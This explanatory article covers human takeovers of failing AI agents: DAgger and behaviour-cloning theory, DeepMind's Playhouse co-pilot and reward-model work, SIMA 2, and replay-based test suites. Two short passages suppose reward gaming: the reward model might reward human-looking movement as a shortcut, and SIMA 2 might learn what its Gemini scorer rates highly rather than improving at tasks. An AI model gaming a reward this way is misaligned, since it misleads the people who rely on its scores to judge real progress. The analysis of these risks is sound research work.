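# Human takeovers of failing AI agents: finding weak points, training on corrections and building tests

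## What a takeover is and why cloned agents need corrections

A takeover happens when a person takes control from a robot or a software agent in the middle of a task because the agent has failed or is about to. Suppose a robot arm clearing a table lifts a plastic cup by the rim. The cup slips out and rolls away, but the gripper keeps closing where the cup used to be. The person supervising uses a joystick to steer the arm to the cup, grip it properly and set it in the dish rack, then releases the joystick. The robot moves on to the plates. A computer records the camera images and the arm's movements throughout, along with the times when the person took control and gave it back.

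The recording has three uses. It provides a demonstration that people clearing a table in the normal way would hardly ever produce, because it starts with a loose cup. It also shows the second at which somebody who knows the task and was watching the robot decided that things were going wrong. Finally, it can also serve as a test case if engineers can recreate the scene just before the takeover, run a new version of the robot's software from there and check where the cup ends up.

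An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one run of a policy acting on its own. The simplest way to make a policy is behaviour cloning, in which people perform the task while a computer records each situation and the action they took. A network then learns to reproduce the action from the situation by ordinary supervised learning. Nobody has to define a reward, and the robot does not have to move until training is over.

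### How small errors compound

A cloned policy learns from situations that people reached, but when it runs, its own actions determine what it observes next. A slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly unfamiliar view, where the next movement is more likely to be wrong, and the errors build up until the policy reaches situations that no demonstration covered. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (Malato, Jehkonen and Hautamäki, 2022) reports this problem in an agent that searched for caves in the video game Minecraft. The agent kept tilting its camera in one direction until it saw only sky or only grass, and in 14 of 20 test games it got stuck on walls or blocks for very long stretches. Human players don't normally keep looking at the ground, so the recordings presumably contained few examples of how to look up again.

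More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to steer a kart round a track floating in space, where a bad enough steering error makes the kart fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps all looked much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake.

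Ross and Bagnell showed how bad this can get in an earlier paper, from 2010. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, so that a run that goes wrong throughout has a total penalty of T. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Then the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the clone makes Tε mistakes over a run, and each can spoil up to T steps. The bound is tight in the sense that, on some tasks, the extra penalty grows with the square of T.

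If a clone errs once in 10,000 steps, the bound on damage over a 100-step task is 100² × 0.0001 = 1, which is tolerable. Over a 1,000-step task, which is ten times longer, the bound is a hundred times larger: 100, or a tenth of the worst possible damage.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

The remedy of Ross and colleagues was to collect the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

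1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recording by cloning.
2. That policy runs, and the computer records every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those situations. In the basic version these actions serve only as labels, and nobody executes them.
4. The new pairs of situation and action join all the earlier data, and the next policy learns from the whole collection.
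5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

On the floating track each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The proof works like a series of imaginary takeovers, one for each of the T steps. In each, the learner acts up to and including that step, and then the expert finishes the task. The learner's action at that step is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost. Leaving the constant aside, if u is 5, a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps adds at most 0.05 to the total cost on the task of 100 steps and 0.5 on the task of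 1,000, so the bound grows in proportion to the task's length.

This comparison slightly favors DAgger. Its ε refers to errors in the situations the learner reaches, which are more varied than the expert's, and the network may not achieve an error rate as low as one in 10,000 there. Also, u is small only if the expert can recover quickly. A dropped plastic cup takes a few seconds to pick up, but a dropped wine glass can ruin the whole task, in which case u is about as large as T and the bound grows with T² again.

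Step 3 also suits computers better than people. In another experiment, on the game Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues used a planning program as the expert. It had full access to the game's internal state and could label 5,000 data points a round. A person has to name the right joystick position without feeling how the vehicle responds. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes problems with labelling drone flights this way. The labeller never controls the drone, so nothing stops it from crashing. A label can fail to capture whether the person meant a minor correction or a sharp turn. In earlier drone work, people had to label each flight afterwards, on slowed-down video. Letting the expert's actions through some of the time does not solve the problem either, because, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*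 (2026), constant switching between policy and expert makes the system oscillate, and people then find it hard to correct.

So people take over instead. In the 2018 drone study, a person watched a cloned policy try to land a simulated quadrotor on a small platform. The person held a joystick trigger to take control and released it to give control back, and the policy retrained on the new data during the session. Four participants tried demonstrations only, takeovers only, and half of each, with the same total number of training episodes in each condition. Policies trained on the mixture landed more reliably than those trained on demonstrations alone and needed on average 32% less data. Four people and one simulated task are thin evidence, but the reasoning is sound enough, because the person spends effort only where the policy has a blind spot. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the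 expert decides when to step in, rests on the same idea.

DAgger collects a label for every situation the learner reached, whereas a takeover supplies actions only for the situations the person then steers through. The learner's own part of the run stays unlabelled, except that the takeover implies the person saw a problem at the end of it. The linear bound does not automatically apply to such data.

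### When cloning is enough, and when corrections beat it

For more than a decade the quadratic penalty was the standard theoretical case for corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then showed that under certain conditions it disappears. Their version of cloning uses the log loss, which penalises a network according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action, where the older analysis simply counted wrong actions. (Developers already train language models with it.) With n demonstrations, the extra cost is then at most about

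R × log|Π| / n

where R is the most reward a whole run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the network could turn out to be, a measure of how much there is to learn. The length of the task does not appear. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the extra cost grows linearly, as it does for DAgger.

The argument uses the probability that the clone and expert disagree anywhere in a whole run. Until they first disagree, they have been through the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. The clone therefore incurs no extra error from facing its own situations instead of the expert's. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on this in every case, even where recovery is easy. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones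 did no worse on longer tasks. On a bracket-matching task, clones did worse as the strings got longer, because longer strings need a more complicated expert.

The conditions are that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same parameters serve at every step. Human experts break at least the first two. When the expert's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case again grows with T², and consulting the expert during training does not fix this. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of policies that the learner cannot represent exactly. A self-driving car may not be able to read the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a robot without a sense of touch may bring a peg to a hole and then fail to insert it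 as a person would. Such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, and demonstrations alone do not show which ones are serious.

Robots pose a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A clone can choose exactly the same chess move as an expert, but it will not choose exactly the same joint angle, so some disagreement during a run is almost certain and the argument from whole runs does not help. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which a smooth, deterministic clone's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the expert's data. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. Where disturbances may grow, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid the problem in general. These results support the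 use of takeovers but are not decisive, because there are other remedies for systems where disturbances die away. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) did much better in the paper's simulations, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations also help.

The clearest proof that corrections can beat cloning comes from Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, and it depends on how the expert's effort is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, whereas Li and Zhang count individual labelled situations, and their algorithm asks for one label per rollout. Suppose that one label takes C times as much effort as one step of an ordinary demonstration, and that a single mistake loses at most μ points if the expert takes over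 after it (the same idea as u above). Corrections then have the better guarantee as long as C is well below R/μ. On a task worth R = 100 points where a mistake loses at most μ = 5, the break-even point is about 20, so a correction can take several times as much effort as a demonstrated step and still be worthwhile. In tests on four simulated robots, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, although the experts were neural networks and the labels were free of human error.

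Li and Zhang also give a reason for cloning first and correcting afterwards, as practitioners usually do. In their example, a path runs along a cliff, with a safe slope beside it and a rest area below the slope. The expert never strays into the rest area, so a clone that ends up there hasn't learned how to leave. A learner that starts from nothing and relies on corrections falls off the cliff too early and too often to reach many states where a correction would be useful. A learner that has cloned the path first can wander into the rest area, get its correction there and carry on. The example is built to make this point, but real robots show a similar pattern, in which demonstrations keep the policy running long enough to make mistakes worth correcting.

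The case for corrections may be stronger still when the expert makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a stray action with some small probability at each step, and a learner that tries to match the expert without the stray actions. At a 5% slip rate, only about 6 in 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps contain no slip. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows exponentially with the length of the task, whereas a learner that can query the same expert in situations the learner itself reaches needs a number that grows only polynomially. The experiments use language models that learn from other models, so applying the results to human operators is an extrapolation.

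These results don't quite describe a takeover, because they assume an expert who labels situations one at a time. Li and Zhang remark that a short stretch of corrective control may well take less effort than labelling each situation in it, but they leave the question of effort to future work. Theory gives good reasons to want expert actions where a policy goes wrong, but how much a given takeover helps is still mostly an experimental question.

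### Who triggers the takeover

In the cup example and the drone study, the person watching decided when to step in. The same is true in DeepMind's Playhouse, a simulated house in which a second person takes over when the agent fails. Each takeover records a human judgement and when it was made. But people react late, so the decisive error usually happens some time before the takeover. They also get bored, so a stretch without a takeover is only weak evidence that all was well. Nervous and relaxed supervisors will also produce quite different records from the same policy.

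Instead, a program can monitor the policy and alert a person when the situation looks unfamiliar or dangerous, so the person doesn't have to watch every minute. The 2018 drone paper mentions a related scheme in which a classifier, trained on human interaction, detects unsafe states and passes control to a safe backup policy. The resulting record captures the program's estimate of trouble but omits the failures it did not predict, which are often the ones that matter most for finding weak points.

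Control can also change hands on a fixed protocol, at preset times or with a preset probability. DAgger has an optional setting in which the expert controls every step in the first round, half of them on average in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. On Super Mario Bros. this did slightly better than leaving the learner alone after the first round, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert freed Mario from obstacles where he would otherwise have been stuck for the rest of the stage, filling the data with copies of one situation. Under a fixed protocol the expert steps in at good moments and bad ones alike, so a takeover doesn't show that anyone thought something was wrong, but the sample also isn't skewed by anyone's sense of what looks dangerous.

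## DeepMind's Playhouse: a second person takes over when the agent fails

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) described an agent that followed people's instructions in a simulated house. In some sessions a second person watched the agent and took control when it failed. The agent is long out of date, but those sessions produced unusually detailed data, including the agent's mistakes, a person's corrections, and other people's opinions on which moments had gone well or badly.

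### The house and the game

The Playhouse is a 3D video-game world in which a program rearranges the rooms, furniture, toys and household objects for each session. Each player controls a virtual robot that can walk around, pick up and turn objects, and type messages. One player, the setter, thinks up tasks and questions. The other, the solver, carries out the tasks and answers the questions. To keep the sessions varied, the researchers often gave the setter a prompt, such as asking for three objects in a row, and a rule about wording, such as avoiding the words "bed", "door" and "window". A setter prompted to ask whether something exists could ask whether there was a blue duck in a room with no furniture.

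A program that scores this kind of play would be very hard to write, because even a request to set a cup down nearby can take many forms, and people will disagree about what counts as near. So the team began with behaviour cloning. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained this way on nearly three years of recorded play between pairs of people, in five-minute episodes. People then played as setters with the agent as solver, without trying to make it fail. They judged it successful in just over 70% of interactions, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers.

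Besides letting errors compound, cloning gives every moment the same importance, even though idling took up 69% of the recorded play in the Playhouse on average. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same team, points out that a cloned agent gets as much credit for correctly doing nothing as for correctly grasping an object, although the grasp may happen only once in a task and decide whether it succeeds. A clone can therefore predict human actions well on average and still fail at the one action that matters. The researchers got information from people about which moments mattered.

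### The co-pilot

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) added two kinds of episode to the recordings of people playing with people. In one, a human setter played with the clone as solver. In the other, a second person joined them as co-pilot. The co-pilot saw the agent's view of the house and had instructions to take over the agent's robot after a prominent failure, complete the task and return control. The setters worked from the same prompts in both kinds of episode, so the co-pilots saw the agent attempt the same range of tasks.

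During a takeover, the software blocked the agent's movements and messages, and the robot followed the co-pilot's controls. The agent's network kept running, and the software fed it the co-pilot's actions as its own previous actions. This kept the actions recorded in the network's memory, which carries a summary of the episode from one step to the next, consistent with what the camera showed. If the co-pilot turned right when the agent would have turned left, and the memory received "left" together with a view swinging to the right, the agent would have to act on a muddled account of the last few seconds when it got control back. The agent didn't learn from the substituted actions at the time, since its parameters stayed the same, but they let it carry on sensibly from where the co-pilot left off.

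The software also recorded at every step whether the agent or the co-pilot was in control. Engineers can use this flag to find the agent's failures in a large archive without watching all of it, and the team used it to pick candidate scenarios for its Standardised Test Suite, a set of recorded moments for testing new agents. The flag also separates the agent's actions from the person's. Engineers would need this to clone only the corrected demonstrations, in which a person starts from the agent's failure and completes the task. Without it, the new policy would also learn to copy the agent's mistakes.

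Because co-pilots waited for a prominent failure, the flag misses smaller faults. An agent that wanders through two wrong rooms before it finds the right one may never trigger a takeover. A separate group of people watched the recordings afterwards and supplied some of the missing detail.

### Five million marks

These raters watched episodes from the solver's viewpoint, moving back and forth through the video with the mouse. They marked progress when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and regression when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress, while picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking objects over counted as regression. Raters also marked the solver's remarks, counting a relevant question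 to the setter as progress.

The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had a single rater. The episodes covered all three kinds of session: two people, a person with the agent, and a person with the agent and a co-pilot. Abramson and colleagues report only the total, so the number of marks from episodes with a co-pilot is unknown.

### Comparing moments within one episode

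DeepMind used the marks to train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score how well an agent is doing. Researchers often train such models by showing people two attempts at a task and asking which is better. This works for two summaries of the same article, but two Playhouse episodes usually differ in their rooms, objects, tasks and conversation, so a rater would have little basis for preferring one. Starting both attempts from the same point is of limited help, because long interactions soon diverge.

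Abramson and colleagues instead compared earlier and later moments of the same episode. If a rater marked progress between two moments, they took this to mean that the rater preferred the later one. If the rater marked a mistake, they took it to mean that the rater preferred the earlier one. They called their method the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 model of how people choose between two options. In the original model, each option has a utility U, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

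σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probability is 50% when the utilities are equal, 73% when A's is one point higher, and 95% when A's is three points higher.

In the Playhouse version, a network takes in everything the solver has seen and read up to some moment and outputs a single number, the utility at that moment. For training, the algorithm takes pairs of moments from an episode. Let u₁ be the utility at the earlier moment and u₂ the utility at the later one. The loss, which training tries to make small, depends on the marks that fall between them:

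- If there are only positive marks, the loss is −log σ(u₂ − u₁).
- If there are only negative marks, the loss is −log σ(u₁ − u₂).
- If there are no marks, the loss is C × (u₂ − u₁)², where C is a constant that sets how much these pairs count.
- If there are marks of both kinds, the algorithm skips the pair.

This version comes from the paper's pseudocode. An equation in the main text has a different sign and would not work as a loss, because training could lower it without limit.

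In an invented episode, the setter asks for the orange duck on the bedroom shelf. At 40 seconds the agent is standing empty-handed in front of some toys. At 45 seconds it picks up a red ball, which a rater later marks negative. At 55 seconds the co-pilot takes over and drops the ball, then picks up the duck at 60 seconds, which gets a positive mark.

Only the negative mark falls between the moments at 40 and 50 seconds. Early in training, the network might give the first moment a utility of 0.2 and the second 0.7, wrongly rating holding the ball above holding nothing. It then assigns the rater's actual preference a probability of σ(0.2 − 0.7), or 38%, and the loss is −log 0.38, about 0.97. Training raises the first utility and lowers the second. If the first is still 0.2 when the second reaches −0.8, the probability is σ(1.0), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31.

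The pairs without marks help the model learn when utility changed. A positive mark at 60 seconds implies that utility rose between 50 and 65 seconds, but a gradual rise over those 15 seconds would fit the mark as well as a jump when the duck leaves the floor. The squared term penalises any change over a stretch with no marks, so it pushes the change towards the mark. However, it also makes the model treat every unmarked moment as neutral, including moments that a rater missed. Most episodes had only one rater, so nobody else was likely to notice these omissions.

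For about a third of the episodes, the researchers also created an extra bad example, either by replacing the setter's instruction with one from another episode or by replacing the solver's remarks. For example, putting a duck on a shelf is a mistake if the instruction was to count the chairs. These examples are easy to make and train the network to check behaviour against the instruction. They can't show how the agent itself tends to fail, so the team also needed real failures.

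### Why a mistake and its correction make good material

According to Abramson and colleagues, episodes between two people typically contained long stretches of good behaviour, while episodes with a co-pilot typically contained the agent's mistakes and their corrections. Co-pilot episodes are especially useful to a model that compares moments within an episode. In the duck example, utility should fall when the agent picks up the ball and rise when the co-pilot picks up the duck. Because the house, the instruction and the objects are the same both times, the network has to base the difference on what the solver did rather than on an incidental detail of the room's layout.

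The correction also starts from a situation that the agent's own policy led to. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what its raters saw. If all the good behaviour in the data came from skilled human players and all the bad behaviour from the agent, the model might be unreliable at scoring a good move made from a bad position. A takeover provides examples of such moves.

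There are two possible problems. First, the algorithm skips pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them, such as those at 40 and 65 seconds. It never directly learns whether the situation after a repair is better or worse than before the mistake, and must infer this from the fall and the rise. Since every mark counts equally, it may barely distinguish a trivial slip from a disaster. Second, in an episode with a takeover, the negative marks probably cluster while the agent is in control and the positive marks while the person is. People and agents move differently on camera, so the network could learn to reward human-looking movement as a shortcut. The published experiments didn't test for this.

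### From utility to a better agent

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. Here the reward at each step was the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

where x_t stands for everything the solver has observed up to step t. In the example, utility goes from 0.2 to −0.8 when the agent picks up the ball, so the rewards over that stretch add up to −1.0. If utility then rises to 0.4 with the duck in hand, the rewards over the repair add up to 1.2. The total is 0.2, the difference between the last utility and the first. An agent therefore can't pile up reward by picking up the duck and putting it down again, provided the model really does take back what it gave. (In training, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 4%, so the sum is not exact.)

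The agent also needed instructions while it practised, and having people give them live would have been too slow. The researchers instead recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's movements and messages step by step, while the agent acted freely as solver. A replayed setter cannot answer a question or adjust to what the agent does. The team also tried agents that had learned to imitate setters. Solvers that practised with these did equally well in live sessions but worse on difficult test scenarios.

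In the replay, the agent practiced from the start of the episode, before anything had gone wrong, so it would face a recorded mistake again only if it repeated that mistake. Later sections call this starting point the nominal start.

The agent continued behaviour cloning throughout the reinforcement learning. Half of each training batch came from its own practice and half from human play. Cloning kept its behaviour recognisable to people, which mattered because the reward model could not be trusted on behaviour very different from its training data.

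### Results

In the final test, people gave the agent instructions for five minutes and judged whether each interaction had succeeded. The agent that combined cloning with reinforcement learning succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent with cloning alone, and was also quicker. Abramson and colleagues describe this as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. The 2021 figure of just over 70% gives a rough idea of how often the agent with cloning alone succeeded, although it comes from a separate evaluation of a slightly smaller network.

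Neither longer training nor model size explains the difference. On a scripted task of putting one object next to another, the clone stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. On scenarios from human play, the improved agent with 71 million parameters beat a clone with 165 million. The source of the reward also mattered. Another agent, which learned from hand-written reward programs for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but badly on the scenarios from human play.

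The form of the reward model also mattered. The researchers tried training a network to predict the marks directly. At each step this autoregressive model, which takes its own previous output as an input, gave probabilities for a positive mark, a negative mark or none. During reinforcement learning it sampled one of these outcomes and gave the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0. An agent trained this way improved on the clone but did significantly worse than one trained with the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and don't explain the result. A likely reason is that marks are rare, about one every 20 seconds, and their exact timing depends on when the rater happened to click. The autoregressive model has to predict the click itself, while the Bradley-Terry model only has to put two moments in the right order.

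The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. Abramson and colleagues also warn that the agent could become short-sighted. Raters find it easiest to judge whether the last few seconds went well, and an agent trained on such judgements may avoid a necessary step that looks bad. Corrections often contain such steps. For example, fixing a tower with the wrong block at the bottom requires taking it apart. A rater who marks that as regression trains the reward model to favour leaving the tower as it is.

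### Two rounds of building towers

A reward model that reflects one agent's behaviour may become unreliable as the agent changes. The remedy the team tried was to repeat the whole cycle, much as DAgger keeps collecting labels from each new version of a policy. They tested this on one task, building towers:

1. People asked the cloned agent to build towers of various kinds, in 55,000 episodes.
2. Raters marked these episodes, and the team trained a reward model on the marks and a first improved agent on the reward model.
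3. People played another 66,000 episodes with the improved agent, and raters marked those too.
4. The team updated the reward model with both sets of episodes and trained a second agent, starting again from the clone's parameters.

According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), a blog post that accompanied the paper, the clone succeeded in 28% of test cases, the first improved agent in 57% and the second in 72%. Human players succeeded in 61%.

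The human figure is an average over ordinary players, and expert players did far better on the team's other tests, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The second agent's reward model had more than twice as much tower data, and some of the data came from a better agent. The comparison between rounds doesn't show which of these changes helped. To find out, the researchers would have had to collect all 121,000 episodes with the original clone and train a third agent for comparison. They note that the effect of the amount of data needs more research.

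The description of this experiment includes setters and raters but no co-pilots. As far as the paper shows, the rise from 28% to 72% came from people's judgements of what the agent did by itself, not from takeovers.

### What the takeovers themselves contributed

In their appendix, Abramson and colleagues give two reasons for recording episodes with a co-pilot: they test what the agent can do, and they supply demonstrations of how to put things right in the situations it handles worst. The agent did not learn to copy those demonstrations, because the cloning part of its training used only episodes between two people. Takeovers could still influence its training through the reward model, which learned from raters' marks on takeover episodes among others, and perhaps through the pool of recorded setters whose instructions the agent practised on.

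The paper also doesn't measure how much the takeovers helped the reward model. It has no ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what difference it makes) for the episodes with a co-pilot. A simple one would have replaced them with the same number of marked episodes in which the agent played without help. Another experiment would have added the co-pilots' actions to the cloning data, which the control flag would have made easy. Without either, the 89% is evidence for learning from human judgements within an episode, but it is little evidence about the value of corrections. Later robot methods such as RLIF and RECAP address that more directly because they train rewards or value functions on people's corrections.

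The appendix to the team's other 2022 paper, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, describes nine agents: the original clone, versions with less data, larger and smaller networks, one without vision, and a few with changes to the architecture. None of the descriptions mentions training on takeovers. This is only weak evidence that nobody tried it, because the team had evaluated more than 500 agents by then and described only the ones it wanted to highlight.

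The Playhouse work established a careful way to record takeovers and a sensible way to learn from marks on them, but it left unknown whether the takeovers were worth the second person's time. A co-pilot has to watch the whole session to contribute a few corrections, while a rater can skim a recording afterwards. The project also collected more than 25 years of interaction, so the corrections might have added little even if each one was valuable.

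### After the Playhouse: SIMA

DeepMind kept using the simulated house but added a much wider range of worlds. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in commercial video games and in research environments, including the Playhouse. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), builds on DeepMind's Gemini language model and still trains partly in the Playhouse.

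SIMA 2's training data still include setter and solver play, in which one person gives live instructions to another. The human data also include free play that players annotated afterwards, attempts at specific tasks from saved points in a game, and judgements of whether an attempt succeeded. Some raters compared two attempts at the same instruction side by side, which was difficult to do with free-form Playhouse episodes. The SIMA Team lists no takeovers. A small set of examples with reasoning and dialogue added by Gemini includes some error correction, but these are recordings of successful play, and nothing suggests that a person took over from a failing agent.

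Gemini models have also done some of the work that people did in the Playhouse. In one experiment, SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not trained on. One Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The main human input was a small set of comparisons, which the researchers used to adjust the scoring instructions. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list, but after several rounds of practice it succeeded at all of them. When the task-setting model could choose tasks freely, it used the scores to focus on the agent's weak skills, such as using the game's unfamiliar crafting menu.

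Finding weak points had been part of the co-pilot's job, and here a program does it with no person watching. But the scores on the fixed list came from the same kind of model that supplied the reward, so part of the improvement could be the agent learning what such a model scores highly rather than getting better at the tasks. In a more reassuring separate test, a person gave the instructions, and the agent that had practised on freely chosen tasks got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This kind of practice depends on the agent sometimes succeeding by itself. If it never finds the right way out of a situation, the scoring model has no good attempt to reward, but a person who takes over can supply one.

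## The Standardised Test Suite: replaying recorded moments to score agents

In 2022 DeepMind used recorded moments from the Playhouse to build a test for new agents, the Standardised Test Suite (STS). A program replays a recorded episode up to a chosen moment, the agent acts on its own from there, and people judge the result. The published scores come from ordinary or deliberately difficult moments, but the method would work the same way for takeovers.

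### Why the team needed another test

The team most trusted live evaluation, in which people give the agent instructions and judge how it does. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, this took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. People chose their own instructions, so no two agents faced the same test. They also gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which made weak agents look better than they were. Live evaluation also required agents to run in real time, and the team's largest agent was too slow to be tested this way.

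Measures that took fewer resources also had problems. One was log probability, which measures how much probability a cloned agent gives to the actions people took in recordings left out of its training. A computer can calculate this automatically, but the measure weights every step equally, as cloning does, so an agent can score well and still get the decisive action wrong. The team also wrote scripted tasks, in which a program gives the agent a request, such as lifting an object, and then checks whether the agent did it, but for many requests nobody knows how to write the check.

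### From recording to score

The suite works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a scenario, which consists of a recorded episode, a handover point and a fixed length of time for the agent to act.
2. A program restores the episode's starting layout and replays it up to the handover point. The agent receives the images and text that the recorded solver received, and the software forces it to take the recorded actions.
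3. At the handover point the agent begins to choose its own actions, and it carries on until the time runs out. What it does in this period is its continuation.
4. Human raters watch a video of the continuation and place a single marker at the first success or the first failure, whichever comes sooner.
5. The agent's score is the percentage of its continuations that succeed.

Forcing the recorded actions in step 2 keeps the agent's memory consistent with the images, just as feeding it the co-pilot's actions did during a takeover. The researchers can set the handover point at the moment of the instruction or later, such as after the solver has walked up to the right shelf. A later handover leaves less for the agent to do and tests a narrower skill.

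In one scenario the setter typed "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The human solver in the recording picked up a pillow and touched the correct candle with it. In a successful continuation, the agent did almost the same. In an unsuccessful one, it picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion, using the wrong tool on the wrong target. The researchers concluded that the agent had understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the instruction as a whole. The agent walked and grasped competently, which suggests that more practice at handling objects would not have fixed the problem.

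The first suite had 16 categories, such as lifting things, arranging objects and answering yes/no questions, with ten scenarios in each. Every agent attempted every scenario ten times, which made 1,600 continuations per agent. Agents pick their actions partly at random, so the repeats help show how reliable a skill is. Ten successes out of ten suggest the agent has the skill, while three may just mean it is guessing well.

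Scores by category also help expose guessing that a single overall score would hide. An agent without vision did reasonably well at answering questions, presumably because many of them have only a few likely answers, but it failed almost completely at following instructions.

### Agreement with live evaluation

Skimming a video is much quicker than thinking up instructions and playing an episode, and the suite took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation did. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer people.

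To check the quicker test against live evaluation, the researchers compared how different measures ranked their agents. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the agents in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The suite's correlation with live evaluation was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for log probabilities. Log probabilities were useful mainly for identifying poor agents, because the good ones all had nearly the same value.

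The paper's significance levels imply that it compared only about 19 agents. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.9 for the suite and from about 0.25 to 0.85 for scripted tasks, so the suite's correlation is probably higher, but not certainly. The researchers also suggest that one could choose scenarios to raise the correlation. The result would then need to be checked on new agents, since a suite chosen to agree with past live evaluations will do so even if it predicts new ones poorly.

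Later work on robots supports these doubts about log probabilities. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket with a cheap robot arm. He compared the results of 930 real rollouts with a related measure of error, the average difference between a policy's movements and a person's in demonstrations left out of training. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with larger errors tended to succeed more often. The policy with the smallest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. This reversal was partly because the measure covered a longer stretch of future movement for some policies than for others. But SmolVLA and π0.5, for which it covered the same length, had almost the same error and succeeded 38% and 73% of the time.

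The main reason was that some policies never moved the arm from its resting position. This ended 96% of rollouts for the policy with the smallest error. Demonstrations cannot reveal the fault, because the person in them always moved. A continuation would reveal it only if the policy took over at the nominal start. If the replay had already carried the arm halfway to the ball, the policy might have finished the task quite well. The study covers one task on one arm, so the reversed ranking may not be typical, but any test that only compares predictions with demonstrations would miss this fault.

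*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a less extreme result from SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tests. Across six versions of policies for a Google robot, accuracy at predicting recorded actions had an average correlation of only 0.31 with real success, while success in a simulator made to look like the real scene had a correlation of 0.92. How a policy performs in a realistic simulator seems to be much better evidence of real success than how well it predicts recorded actions.

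### What a human score of 73% means

People who attempted the suite's scenarios averaged about 73%, while experts could get close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 25, the player hadn't tried to do the task. Another 34 failed because the player was clumsy or inattentive, ran out of time or couldn't control the avatar. The other 41 failed because of how they were rated. The rater made a plain mistake in 11 and was very strict in 15, and the answer was ambiguous in the last 15, often because people disagreed about a colour. If the sample is typical, counting all 41 as successes would raise the human average to about 84%.

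An agent that scores above 73% has therefore beaten a group that included distracted players, some of them marked by strict raters. The score is better for comparing agents with each other than for measuring how close they are to human ability. The ratings were good enough for comparing agents, since raters achieved nearly 90% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) on reference episodes with known answers.

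The team tested more than 500 agents on the same 160 scenarios, so some of the improvement may reflect design choices that happened to suit those scenarios. The researchers recommend adding new scenarios in batches and keeping the old versions for comparison, which would help show whether progress carries over.

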